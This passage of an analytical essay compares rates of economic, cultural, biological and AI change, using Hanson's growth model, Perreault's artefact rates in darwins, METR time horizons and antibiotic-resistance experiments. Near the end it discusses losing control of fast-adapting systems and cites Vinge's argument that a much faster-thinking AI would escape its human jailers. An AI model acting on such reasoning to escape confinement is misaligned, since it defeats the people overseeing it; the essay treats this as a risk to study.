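Hanson looked for a pattern in economic growth that might help to predict the next speed-up. He used 54 estimates of world product, the earliest from two million years ago, and modelled them as a few exponential processes that took over from one another. His preferred model joins an old process, x, to a new one, y, as follows:

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The number a determines how sudden the change is. If a is 1, the two processes add together. A higher value makes the faster process take over more abruptly, and a value near zero makes the transition very slow. Hanson's best-fit values of a were 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry.

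| What grows | Doubling time | When it becomes dominant | Speed-up over the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |

To estimate the next doubling time, Hanson assumed that another transition would bring a speed-up similar in size to the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubles every two weeks doubles 26 times in a year, about as many times as the world economy had doubled in the previous two million years.

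The narrow range makes the estimate look far more precise than it is. It comes from only three ratios, one of which compares animal brains with economic output, and Hanson acknowledged that these are not directly comparable. When he added the exponential processes together, the same method gave doubling times from 0.05 to 4 years. His predictions also changed between versions. In June 1998, Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* predicted a next doubling time of between one month and four years. The May 2000 version gave weeks, and the abstract of Hanson (2000), dated December, gave days.

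Hanson had only two population figures for the time before 10,000 BC: ten thousand people two million years ago, and half a million, which he dated to 750,000 BC. Two figures are too few to tell whether the population grew steadily in between or rose and collapsed many times. The economic historian Brad De Long, who supplied most of the series, calculated early output from population growth, so for most of history the output figures are not independent of the population figures.

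The model has also failed some tests that are now possible. Hanson used his preferred model to estimate when the industrial economy would have doubled as many times as the farming or hunting economy had before the next one replaced it. The estimates were 1976 and 1996, both past when he published the model. The model also put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020, when output should have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years. World output has grown by around 3% a year in recent decades, which doubles it in about 23 years.

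Separate growth modes may not even exist. Hanson also fitted a single curve that accelerates continuously, but its average error was 10%, against 1.7% for his preferred model, and it reached infinity in 2004. The preferred model fits better partly because it has eight numbers to adjust. *A note on historical economic growth* describes dramatically faster growth since the Industrial Revolution as undisputed, but leaves open whether it came from continuous acceleration or from a new mode.

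Neither pattern fits the last century especially well. Growth has been roughly constant since 1900, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. The report also gives a reason growth could speed up that does not rely on Hanson's curve. An economy can invest its output in more machines, but people still have to work with them, and investment does not produce more people. If AI could do nearly all of that work, more machines would mean more output, which would pay for still more machines. This argument depends on how completely AI can replace human labour, and two million years of population estimates provide almost no evidence about that.

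### Does evolution itself accelerate?

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the broader claim that biological evolution and technology are one accelerating process, in which each stage uses the products of the last to create the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. His charts show milestones such as the first cells, mammals, humans, writing and computers arriving at shorter and shorter intervals.

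The choice of milestones can create this pattern of acceleration. Suppose someone picks one event from about ten million years ago, one from a million, one from a hundred thousand, and so on down to a hundred years ago. Each gap will be a tenth as long as the one before it, whatever the events are. Few people choose dates so neatly, but most know recent history in more detail than ancient history, which has a similar effect. A scholar in the year 1000 who chose events this way would have found history accelerating towards the year 1000.

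It is safer to follow one quantity over time. The largest animal brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years for 550 million years, with no general increase in the growth rate. Brains in the human lineage then grew about 20 times as fast. Growth in world economic output did speed up enormously, but it came from people and their culture, so it does not show that natural selection became faster.

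*Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) quotes Yudkowsky's account of a conversation with Kurzweil about a graph of Moore's law. On the graph, a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same trend. If greater intelligence speeds up technology, the trend should steepen once computers overtake people. It would stay the same only if better computers contributed little to progress, or if the remaining problems became harder just fast enough to offset that contribution.

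*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) also connects evolution with a technological singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, but starts from the design of learning systems. Erden compares current machine learning with the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that combined natural selection with genetics, and thinks AI designers should learn from later research on how organisms develop.

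According to Erden, a neural network tends to overwrite old knowledge when it learns a new task. Developers can prevent this by mixing in examples from earlier tasks, but Erden expects that to become impractical for a system that keeps learning from new experience. A network with this problem cannot accumulate knowledge the way a culture does, but its developers can, because they keep the data, the code and the results of earlier experiments and use them to train the next version.

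## Tools and artefacts measured against animals

*The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, by the anthropologist Charles Perreault (2012), tests whether culture changes faster than bodies. Researchers had mostly assumed that it does, because people can pass on improvements to anyone, not only to their children. Perreault shows that this is not obvious, since Japanese swordsmiths followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while the beaks of Darwin's finches in the Galápagos Islands change from one year to the next. To test the assumption, he measured the rate of change in tools using darwins, a unit for the rate of biological evolution.

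He collected 573 rates of change in artefacts, most of them from North American archaeology. They cover dimensions such as the length of stone projectile points, the thickness of cooking pots, the diameter of clay pipe stems and the length of Iroquois longhouses. Each rate is calculated from the average of one dimension at two dates. For animals, he used 503 published rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil populations, leaving out laboratory animals and populations that people had disturbed.

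The artefacts changed at 4,709 darwins on average and the animals at 3,187. The fastest artefacts were iron and steel projectile points from Saskatchewan, at 614,969 darwins, about twice the fastest animal rate. Such a rate cannot last, because in ten years it would take the points from three centimetres to 14 metres, about 470 times as long. The figure is for a brief change, so comparing it with an average over a million years would be a mistake.

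### The interval effect

Researchers measure higher rates of change over shorter periods. Suppose the average beak size in a finch population fluctuates within a range of 1%. A biologist who sees it change by 1% in one year calculates a rate of about 10,000 darwins. Another, comparing beaks a thousand years apart, may find the same 1% difference and calculate 10 darwins. Over a million years, the same difference gives 0.01 darwins.

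This interval effect has two usual explanations. One is that increases and decreases cancel out over long intervals. The other is that traits stop changing. For example, selection removes birds whose beaks are much too large or too small to crack the available seeds. Once the beak suits those seeds, its size stays roughly constant, so dividing the total change by more years gives a lower rate.

Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, simulated three populations to show how strong the effect can be. All three changed by the same amount in every generation, and only the direction differed:

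- When every step went the same way, the rate was the same over any interval.
- When the direction was random, measuring over ten times as many generations should divide the rate by about three.
- When the steps kept reversing, ten times as many generations divided the rate by ten.

Real mice behaved in much the same way. In an experiment by D. S. Falconer, breeders selected some lines of mice for large bodies and others for small ones over 23 generations, and left control lines unselected. Over longer intervals, the rate fell only slightly in the selected lines, but in the control lines it fell almost as steeply as in the simulated population that kept reversing.

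Gingerich also calculated how quickly evolution could cover the full range of mammal body sizes. The smallest living mammals weigh about 3 grams and the largest about 100 tonnes, a difference of roughly 100 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. At 0.1 standard deviations per generation, which he considered realistic, a steady trend would cross that range in a thousand generations. Even random steps would fill it in about 65,000 generations, and modern mammals have had around ten million. For most of that time, mammals could keep changing only by returning to sizes they had already reached.

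*Fluctuating selection* describes the amount of evolutionary change as nearly independent of elapsed time for up to ten million generations, and attributes this to selection around an optimum that moves very slowly. According to *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts*, models of vertebrate body size show it changing rapidly for a handful of generations, then slowly for more than a million years, and only later in large bursts.

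### Comparing equal intervals

To compare artefacts and animals fairly, Perreault plotted the logarithm of each rate against the logarithm of its interval and fitted one line for artefacts and one for animals. *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals* uses a similar method to compare animals on islands with those on the mainland. Perreault's version is a mixed model, which gives each series of measurements its own starting level, so that a study with 77 pottery measurements doesn't count as 77 independent studies. With t in millions of years, his coefficients give:

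artefacts: ln(rate) = 1.71 − 0.599 × ln(t)

animals: ln(rate) = −1.38 − 0.793 × ln(t)

When the interval is ten times as long, the typical rate falls by a factor of about four for artefacts and six for animals, so changes in artefacts add up more over time. Perreault reports the results for one year and 1,000 years. The seven-year figures below come from putting t = 0.000007 into the two equations.

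| Interval | Animals | Artefacts | Artefact rate divided by animal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 14,707 darwins (1.5% change) | 21,989 darwins (2.2%) | 1.5 |
| 7 years | about 3,100 darwins (2.2%) | about 6,800 darwins (4.9%) | 2.2 |
| 1,000 years | 61 darwins (6%) | 349 darwins (42%) | 5.7 |

Artefacts changed faster than animal bodies, but the difference was small over a year. It became large over centuries because artefacts kept moving further from their original forms, while animal bodies mostly did not. Excluding the fossils widened the gap.

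The animal equation also helps to explain why the brain appears to have evolved faster than the horse tooth. Brain volume grew at about 0.38 darwins over 3.2 million years, equivalent to 0.13 darwins for a length, while Haldane's horse molars changed at 0.036 darwins over 16 million years. For those intervals, the equation predicts 0.10 and 0.028 darwins. Brain growth was thus close to an ordinary rate for an animal trait over three million years, and it appears faster than the change in the horse tooth mostly because it was measured over a shorter interval.

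Perreault then repeated the comparison per generation, using 20 years for people and leaving out the fossils, whose generation times are poorly known. Artefacts changed faster than animals over every interval. He concludes that culture lets people adapt over periods in which only short-lived species can otherwise evolve, while keeping the long childhood and large brain that come with a long life.

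Perreault's data probably miss some of the fastest cultural change. When pots in one place suddenly look different, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the potters changed their style or other people moved in. He tried to use only populations that had stayed in the same place, which tends to exclude sudden changes. Some of the fast rates measured in animals may not reflect evolution, since food and climate can change their bodies without any genetic change.

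Perreault counted only dimensions such as length and thickness, which limits how well his results can be compared with machine intelligence. If hunters replaced a stone point with an iron one of the same length, the measured rate of change would be zero, however much better the iron point worked. He also notes that technology may not represent culture as a whole, and that his results might not extend to social norms, political institutions or the performance of information technology.

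### How much of the effect is noise?

A less interesting explanation for the interval effect is measurement error, which does not shrink when the interval does. Suppose two samples of the same unchanging population differ by 1% because each contains only a few animals. This error alone produces a rate of about 10,000 darwins if the samples are a year apart, but only about 0.01 darwins if they are a million years apart.

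O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, tested how much of the pattern error could explain. They shuffled 5,886 measured changes in the body size of mammals, birds and reptiles so that they were paired with the wrong time intervals. A change in an animal over a few years could be paired with the interval between two dinosaurs. A model fitted to the shuffled data explained, on average, 85.6% of the variation in the real rates, compared with 86.9% for a model fitted to the real data. Almost all of the apparent relation between rate and time therefore remained after shuffling had removed the true relation between change and time.

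They also point to a bias in what scientists choose to study. Over short periods, researchers look at populations where they expect to detect a change. Over long periods, they compare only things similar enough to compare sensibly, such as two dinosaurs rather than a dinosaur and a tree. Both habits make measured rates fall more steeply as the period gets longer.

O'Meara and Beaulieu consider plots of rates against time practically uninformative, even with corrections, and recommend comparing equal intervals instead. Perreault compares equal intervals, but he derives the comparison from fitted lines of the kind they distrust. His result for one year is more doubtful than his result for 1,000 years. The lines for animals and artefacts meet at an interval of about a month, where both change by about 1%, and a difference that small could easily come from which arrowheads survived. Sampling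 error is much less likely to explain a 42% change over 1,000 years. The conclusion that artefacts accumulate more change than bodies is therefore safer than the conclusion that they change 50% faster in any given year.

Researchers could now repeat the animal half of the comparison with far more data. *PROCEED v6.1* (Gorné, Hendry and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of 9,263 records from 428 species, with a median interval of 45 years. With that many records, researchers could compare animals and artefacts over similar intervals and rely less on a line fitted across intervals from months to millions of years.

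### Songs, cars and moths

Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues reached a different result in *The pace of modern culture* (2020). They found that modern culture changes at about the same rate as many animal populations. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* lists the four cultural series they used:

- 17,094 songs from the American Billboard Hot 100 chart, 1960 to 2010
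- 2,210 car models sold in the United States, 1950 to 2010
- 2,203 American, Irish and English novels, 1840 to 1890
- 170,577 clinical articles in the British Medical Journal, 1960 to 2008

Lambert and colleagues tracked many traits in each series, such as loud guitars in songs, engine power and wheelbase in cars, and subjects in novels and medical articles. The animals were Darwin's finches, the scarlet tiger moth, another moth and a snail. Biologists had studied these populations for decades, hoping to observe evolution in progress, and Lambert and colleagues took their rates of change as close to the upper limit for animals. Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) gives the number of animals as a dozen rather than four.

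Leroi and his colleagues measured change in haldanes, a unit that Gingerich named after Haldane. One haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation. For example, Gingerich's students were about a centimetre taller than his own generation, a change of about 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.1 haldanes. Lengths and volumes can be compared in haldanes because the unit measures each trait against its own normal variation. The unit is harder to apply to culture, because someone has to decide how long a generation is. Leroi treats the songs that a song inspires as its offspring and estimates a generation of roughly a year, the time needed to write, produce and release new music.

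Perreault objected to this comparison because the animals also had generations of about a year. He thinks the rate of cultural change should be compared with that of an animal that lives as long as a person. If songs change as fast as moths, he argued, they change far faster than human bodies can. Leroi accepted that even the slowest cultural objects in the study change faster than human biology, but defended using a one-year generation for songs.

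A rate of change per generation depends heavily on how long the generation is. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* covers 25 bird populations that have shifted events such as egg-laying and migration to earlier dates as the climate warms. The median shift was 0.022 standard deviations per year, or 0.044 to 0.088 haldanes (standard deviations per generation) with a generation of two to four years. If a feature of human culture kept changing in one direction at the same yearly rate, it would move by 0.44 standard deviations in a human generation of 20 years. That is more than half of the 10,000-year rise that Akbari and colleagues found in the genetic score for intelligence tests.

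Artefacts often change little over the long term. Lambert and colleagues attribute this to "some constraining force", as quoted in the science magazine Cosmos. Leroi thinks audiences like things that are slightly new but still familiar. Guitar rock disappears from the charts for a while, starts to sound fresh again, returns and then becomes too familiar. The same kind of reversal slows the evolution of finch beaks over long intervals.

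The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Perreault's artefacts changed only 50% faster than animals over one year, and Lambert and colleagues deliberately chose animals in which biologists expected to see evolution. They had no data on computers or mobile phones, though Leroi said that computers would almost certainly evolve very fast compared with animals.

The study's medical series also shows how culture can improve without its measured traits changing much. The general topics in the British Medical Journal were often the same as 50 years earlier, although treatments had improved quickly. An article about a better treatment for heart attacks still counts as an article about heart attacks. Psychologist Thomas Talhelm, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the answer may depend entirely on what researchers count as evolution or as a breakthrough.

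Calendar time may not be the best measure of cultural change either. *Cultural Evolution as a Non-Stationary Stochastic Process* (2016) argues that cultural change depends on how often people interact. A year today contains far more interactions than a year in the Stone Age, so change per interaction may not have accelerated nearly as much as change per year. This might help explain why culture speeds up, but it doesn't give anyone more time to react, so calendar time is still the right measure for questions about human control.

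### AI progress in darwins

The research organisation METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR (2026) found that the time horizon doubled every 196 days in a series that begins with GPT-2 in 2019. Neither METR nor Perreault converts this rate into darwins or compares it with evolution, so the calculation below is new and uses their results.

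A period of 196 days is 0.537 years, or 0.000000537 million years. Dividing ln 2 by this gives a rate of about 1.3 million darwins, or roughly 3.5 million times the human brain's 0.37.

Most of that ratio comes from the choice of intervals. The brain's rate is an average over three million years, while the AI rate is an average over about seven. Perreault's equation predicts a rate of about 3,100 darwins for a typical animal trait measured over seven years. AI progress is only about 400 times as fast as that, so using this rate instead of the brain's reduces the ratio by a factor of more than 8,000.

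A quantity that doubles every 196 days doubles 13 times in seven years, growing to more than 8,000 times its original size. In the same period, a typical animal trait changes by about 2% and a typical artefact by about 5%. The rates in darwins differ much less than these outcomes because the darwin is a logarithmic measure. Animal traits also tend to change in no consistent direction over seven years, while the AI trend has gone in one direction.

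Even the smaller ratio is only an illustration, because task length is not a body measurement. As with computer speed, doubling task length need not double a system's ability, and another measure of the same systems would give a different rate. For example, a percentage score on a fixed test cannot exceed 100, so its rate of improvement would fall towards zero over a long enough period even if the systems kept getting better.

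The time horizon has no fixed ceiling of this kind, but 30 doublings from a horizon of one hour would take about 16 years and lead to tasks that take a person more than 100,000 years. Long before then, either growth would have to slow down or the measure would stop meaning much. Finding no interval effect over seven years is therefore weak evidence about what happens over fifty. *Analyzing Disparity and Rates of Morphological Evolution with Model-Based Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* warns against any comparison of evolutionary rates across different time intervals, and the same caution applies to extrapolating a rate from a short series of AI systems.

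The comparison is also unfair because Perreault's animal rates cover many traits, including some that barely changed, while the time horizon is one series that people chose for its steep rise. Using the fastest animal rate in Perreault's data would reduce the ratio to about four, but it would compare a seven-year trend with what was probably a very brief change. A fairer sample of computing would include features that nobody cites as evidence of progress. For example, an archaeologist using Perreault's method could measure the width of keyboards, which has changed very little over the past few decades.

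## Antibiotic resistance, where evolution outruns engineering

An experiment from the 1880s suggests that people can watch evolution happen, although Charles Darwin thought it was too slow for that. "We see nothing of these slow changes in progress," he wrote in *On the Origin of Species*. In *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, the American biologist Richard Lenski (2017) quotes this line and describes the experiment. The clergyman William Dallinger kept single-celled organisms in an incubator and raised the temperature over several years, until he had strains that grew in heat lethal to the original ones. Lenski acknowledges that some of these strains may have been present from the start or arrived as contaminants.

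Bacteria evolve much faster still. The premise that human biology changes slowly holds, and the contrast with bacteria helps to explain why. For some eighty years, doctors have tried to control bacteria that often adapt faster than anyone can develop new drugs.

### Four causes of speed

In 1988, Lenski started twelve flasks of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, in broth containing a little glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold, or about 6.7 generations, before the glucose runs out. The populations had reached 82,000 generations in September 2025, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025). At 25 years each, that many human generations would take about two million years.

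Useful mutations also turn up sooner in a large population. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation in a long-term evolution experiment with Escherichia coli* gives the volume of each flask as 10 millilitres, with about 50 million cells per millilitre at the end of the day. That makes 500 million cells, nearly all of them new since the last transfer. An E. coli genome has about 4.6 million DNA letters. If cells miscopy one letter in ten billion, then:

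new mutants per day ≈ 500,000,000 × 4,600,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 230,000

*Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) estimates the chance of one particular single-letter mutation at between one in a billion and one in ten billion. At those rates, the mutation occurs in a flask of bacteria once every 2 to 20 days. Assuming 1.2 errors per 100 million letters in each generation, ten thousand prehistoric humans would have waited about 100,000 years for a mutation at one particular letter. Among today's eight billion people, such a mutation occurs nearly 200 times per generation, so a shortage of mutations no longer explains why human biology changes slowly.

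A higher mutation rate has limited benefit because it also makes harmful mutations more common. Half of Lenski's populations evolved unusually high mutation rates, but their growth improved only slightly faster, and several later evolved lower rates again. *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* bases its conclusion on populations that evolved for about 3,000 generations, with starting mutation rates that differed up to 139-fold.

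The last cause is the strength of selection. A mutation with advantage s needs about 2 ln(N) / s generations to spread through a population of N, according to the formula in Yudkowsky's argument about human intelligence. A mutation with a 10% advantage would therefore need about 300 generations, or about a month and a half, to spread through the five million cells that start each day in a flask. When an antibiotic kills all but one resistant cell, the survivor needs only 29 doublings to refill the flask, which takes less than 15 hours if cells divide every half hour.

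### Steady gains in twelve flasks

Researchers freeze samples of each population every 500 generations, so they can thaw the ancestor and grow it in the same flask as its descendants. They measure fitness by how fast the descendants grow relative to the ancestor. After 50,000 generations, or about 20 years, a typical population was about 70% fitter than the ancestor, and most populations differed in fitness by only a few percent. Fitness gains have slowed a great deal, but the measurements so far fit a curve with no upper limit better than a curve with one.

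Per generation, this is no faster than the evolution of the human brain. At the long-run rate Gingerich found in fossils, brain volume also grows by nearly 70% in 50,000 generations, but those generations take about 1.25 million years. The two figures are so close partly by coincidence, since fitness and brain volume are very different traits. Still, the bacteria evolve faster in calendar time mostly because their generations are short.

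### Fifteen years to eat citrate

The broth has always contained citrate, a salt of citric acid, because laboratories kept using a recipe from 1950. The broth has about 12 times as many citrate molecules as glucose molecules. E. coli normally cannot take up citrate when oxygen is present, so this food went unused.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) describe in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* how bacteria in one flask evolved the ability to use citrate in oxygen after about 31,500 generations, or 15 years. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA, putting a second copy of the gene for a citrate transporter next to a genetic switch that is active in oxygen. The cells could now take in citrate, but only by giving up succinate, another useful molecule. A later mutation turned on a gene for recovering the succinate. By generation 33,000, some of their descendants could use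 all the citrate, and these took over the flask. The other eleven populations still have not evolved this ability.

In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted evolution from frozen samples to find out why the ability to use citrate took so long to evolve. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells. They appeared only in samples from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier mutations had probably made the ability easier to evolve.

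Leon and colleagues then inserted the transporter mutation into stored strains. In the ancestor, it gave an advantage of about 1%, but mutations that improved growth on glucose would have outcompeted it. It was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20%. Citrate use had a good chance of spreading only after adaptation to glucose had slowed and further mutations had made the transporter useful again.

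Other microbiologists dispute that the ability was so hard to evolve. *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA* (Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich, 2016) reports that *E. coli* evolved to use citrate within 12 to 100 generations when citrate was the only food, and after one or two transfers when cultures were left for a week between transfers. *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments* (Roth and Maisnier-Patin, 2016) suggests that the ability took longer to evolve in Lenski's experiment because his daily transfers kept interrupting selection for citrate use. Minnich and Hovde add that Lenski's strain has a defective gene for recovering succinate, so it needed one more mutation than K-12, another common laboratory strain.

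Minnich and Hovde also argue that no special history is needed to explain the 15-year delay. They put the combined chance of the two mutations at about one in 100 trillion, which roughly matches their figure for the number of cells produced by then. This argument is weak, because the first mutation survived for many generations before the second arrived, so no cell had to acquire both at once. Their experiments are more persuasive, and suggest that the delay was due at least as much to weak selection as to the difficulty of the task.

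Even then, the bacteria had only switched on a citrate transporter that E. coli already used when oxygen was absent. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli in a novel citrate-only resource environment*, grew citrate users on citrate alone for another 2,500 generations. Their growth improved quickly, but many cells died and the bacteria remained poorly adapted to citrate.

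### Acquiring finished genes

Wild E. coli have sometimes gained the ability to eat citrate much more easily. According to National Geographic's *a new step in evolution* (2008), the few wild strains known to do so all acquired a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from another species of bacteria. This is horizontal gene transfer, in which a bacterium receives genes from a neighbour rather than its parent cell. One cell can copy a plasmid into another by direct contact. Some bacteria take up loose DNA from dead cells, and viruses can carry genes from one bacterium to the next.

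Lenski chose an E. coli strain with no plasmids or working viruses, and the species does not naturally take up loose DNA, so his populations could adapt only through their own mutations. In a hospital or a gut, a resistance gene needs to evolve only once, in any species that can pass it on. A plasmid can also carry resistance to several drugs at once, so treatment with one drug can spread resistance to the others.

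Many resistance genes existed long before people used antibiotics as medicine. Soil microbes have made antibiotics for millions of years, and other microbes living near them have evolved ways to survive. When resistance appears soon after a drug reaches patients, bacteria may be spreading an existing gene rather than evolving a new one. Cumulative culture similarly lets people learn existing techniques instead of inventing them again.

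### Ten thousand times the dose in ten days

*Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes* (Baym, Lieberman and colleagues, 2016) describes a dish, 120 centimetres long and 60 wide, built to watch resistance evolve. The dish was filled with bands of black jelly. The outermost bands contained no antibiotic, and successive bands towards the centre held 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 times the dose of trimethoprim that stops ordinary E. coli from growing. A soft layer on top let the bacteria swim.

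The bacteria spread from the outer bands until the dose stopped them. Then a mutant at the boundary tolerated a higher dose, and its descendants fanned out into the next band. They reached the centre and covered it in about ten days, and samples from there had 10,000 times the original resistance. With another antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, resistance rose 100,000-fold in 12 days. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* reports a similar experiment in which bacteria reached the highest dose of ampicillin within nine days and became about as resistant as bacteria from patients with resistant infections.

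A 10,000-fold rise in ten days is about 13 doublings, or one every 18 hours. In METR's data, the time horizon of AI systems took about seven years to double 13 times. The comparison favours the bacteria because it sets a short burst against a long-term trend, but it shows that blind selection can improve a narrow ability very quickly.

The bacteria still needed the dose to rise in steps. When Baym and colleagues put the highest dose right next to a drug-free area, no bacteria could establish themselves in the high-dose area. They could when a band with an intermediate dose separated the two, unless that dose was too high. Strains with high mutation rates reached the highest dose no sooner than the others.

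The most resistant mutants did not always lead the advance, because some arose behind the front, where their relatives had already used up the food. Researchers moved some of these trapped mutants ahead of the front, where they grew in doses that the leaders could not tolerate.

### Drugs that arrive too slowly

Resistance takes longer to appear in patients than on a laboratory plate, though sometimes not by much. Doctors began treating patients with penicillin in the early 1940s, and reports of resistant staphylococci followed in 1942. Methicillin reached British hospitals around 1960, and microbiologists had found resistant strains there by 1961. But the first reports of vancomycin-resistant enterococci came about 30 years after the drug's introduction in 1958.

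A new antibiotic usually takes at least a decade to develop. MEDBOX's *Antibacterial agents in preclinical development* summarises a World Health Organization (WHO) review of 252 early-stage candidates, which were expected to yield two to five products at best in about ten years. At that pace, a replacement begun when penicillin or methicillin launched would have been ready many years after resistance appeared, whereas resistance to vancomycin took long enough to appear that two or three generations of drugs could have been developed first.

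WHO's *Analysis of antibacterial agents in clinical and preclinical development* (2025) has the latest full count of antibacterial drugs in development, up to February 2025. It includes 90 agents in clinical development, down from 97 in 2023, according to CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics*. Only 15 of the 90 are innovative, according to Business Standard's *WHO flags surge in drug-resistant bacteria, warns of innovation crisis*. Regulators have authorised 17 new antibacterial agents since July 2017, about two per year, and only two of them belong to new chemical classes. ESCMID's *WHO reports on antibacterial agents diagnostics and AMR surveillance* lists five agents in development against the most critical resistant bacteria.

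Part of the problem is money, because doctors hold a new antibiotic in reserve to keep it effective, which limits what its maker can earn. *Global Report Warns of Major Antibiotic Access Gaps in Africa* (Sabiiti, 2026) reports that the number of projects at the major companies under review fell from 92 in 2021 to 60 in 2026. Better funding could produce more drugs, even if each still took a decade. One recent success is gepotidacin, which Express Pharma's *AMR Benchmark 2026* (2026) describes as the first new class of oral antibiotic for uncomplicated urinary infections in nearly 30 years.

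One in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant to treatment in 2023, according to PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025). Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in over 40% of the antibiotics WHO monitored, by an average of 5% to 15% a year. At 10% a year, the resistant share doubles in about seven years. That is far slower than on Baym's plate, because resistant bacteria have to spread between patients and most bacteria are not constantly exposed to the drug.

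Express Pharma reports that drug-resistant infections directly kill more than a million people a year and contribute to over four million deaths in total. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* cites a WHO estimate of 39 million deaths between now and 2050.

### Fast adaptation without intelligence

People have lost some of their control over bacteria, even though bacteria cannot plan, deceive or understand what a drug is. A large population, short generations and strong selection were enough. We therefore cannot assume that the danger of losing control of machines begins only when they become more intelligent than people.

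Bacteria adapt to particular threats, and resistance to one often gives no protection against another. Steam sterilisation kills resistant bacteria as reliably as sensitive ones. Vaccines and clean water prevent infections whether or not antibiotics still work. Bacteria also cannot interfere with the people designing the next drug, so they are a limited model for AI systems that can plan.

Doctors can also slow resistance by using fewer antibiotics. This works partly because resistance often slows bacterial growth. Many of the resistant mutants on Baym's plate grew poorly, and without the drug, sensitive bacteria can outgrow them. If half of a population is resistant, and resistant bacteria leave 1% fewer offspring per generation than sensitive ones, the resistant share falls to 1% about 460 generations after the drug is gone.

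Further mutations can reduce the fitness disadvantage of resistance. Baym and colleagues saw more than 50 such mutations in a single run with trimethoprim and more than 500 with ciprofloxacin. If the disadvantage in the example dropped to 0.1%, the same decline would take about 4,600 generations. The longer doctors wait before restricting a drug, the more time bacteria have to acquire these mutations.

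Finland provides some evidence that restricting antibiotic use can still reduce resistance. In the early 1990s, doctors there cut their use of erythromycin and related antibiotics by roughly 40%. Resistance to these drugs among the streptococci that cause sore throats then fell from about 17% in 1992 to about 9% in 1996. Other changes may have contributed, but resistance fell without a new drug.

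Lower antibiotic use does not always bring resistance down to a safe level. England recorded 21,129 resistant bloodstream infections in 2025 despite declining use, according to Qazinform's *Patients still at risk as antibiotic resistance plans fall short*. Results across Europe are mixed. allAfrica's *Patients Running Out of Options As Antibiotics Stop Working Against Common Infections* (2026) reports that infections with the hospital bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* rose by an estimated 72% between 2019 and 2025, when the target was a 5% fall. Bloodstream infections with resistant *Acinetobacter*, another hospital bacterium, have almost halved since 2021, though they were unusually common that year because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

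Many governments have yet to carry out their plans against resistance. In a WHO survey of 183 countries, 173 had a national plan, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% said theirs had the necessary funding and was fully in operation.

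## Why learning and design can be faster than selection

Natural selection can test a new trait only through the lives of the organisms that carry it. Bacteria can still adapt quickly because they have short generations and huge populations. Large animals have neither advantage, but many can learn.

The mathematician Alan Turing remarked in 1950 that survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages. He proposed building a simple machine, comparable to a child's mind, and then teaching it. The search for a good child machine would resemble evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to genes, changes to it to mutations, and an experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Turing expected an intelligent experimenter to speed this up. Mutations are random, but experimenters who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it. He also pointed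 out that evolution has no record of which combinations of genes have failed, so the same ones can recur.

People can also test an idea by imagining what would happen, and drop a bad one without building anything. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that animals often solve problems no faster than natural selection does, because they have to try things out in the world. He thought imagination let people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could, though he gave no calculation.

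Vinge expected computers to run such mental simulations much faster than people do, and he thought this would make them hard to confine. He had little doubt that a prisoner who thinks a million times as fast as the jailers would find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time, and each of those years lasts 32 seconds for the jailers. But faster testing helps little if a mind cannot think of anything worth testing, and Vinge also asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

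Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, forecast that within 50 to 100 years people would create artificial organisms that could reproduce and evolve. These organisms would have some conscious control over their own reproduction, which would make their evolution partly Lamarckian and therefore extremely fast. Computer viruses were already a primitive example of evolution by design. Random changes almost always broke a virus program, but viruses still formed clear family trees because human programmers kept modifying them.

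### Learning as a guide to evolution

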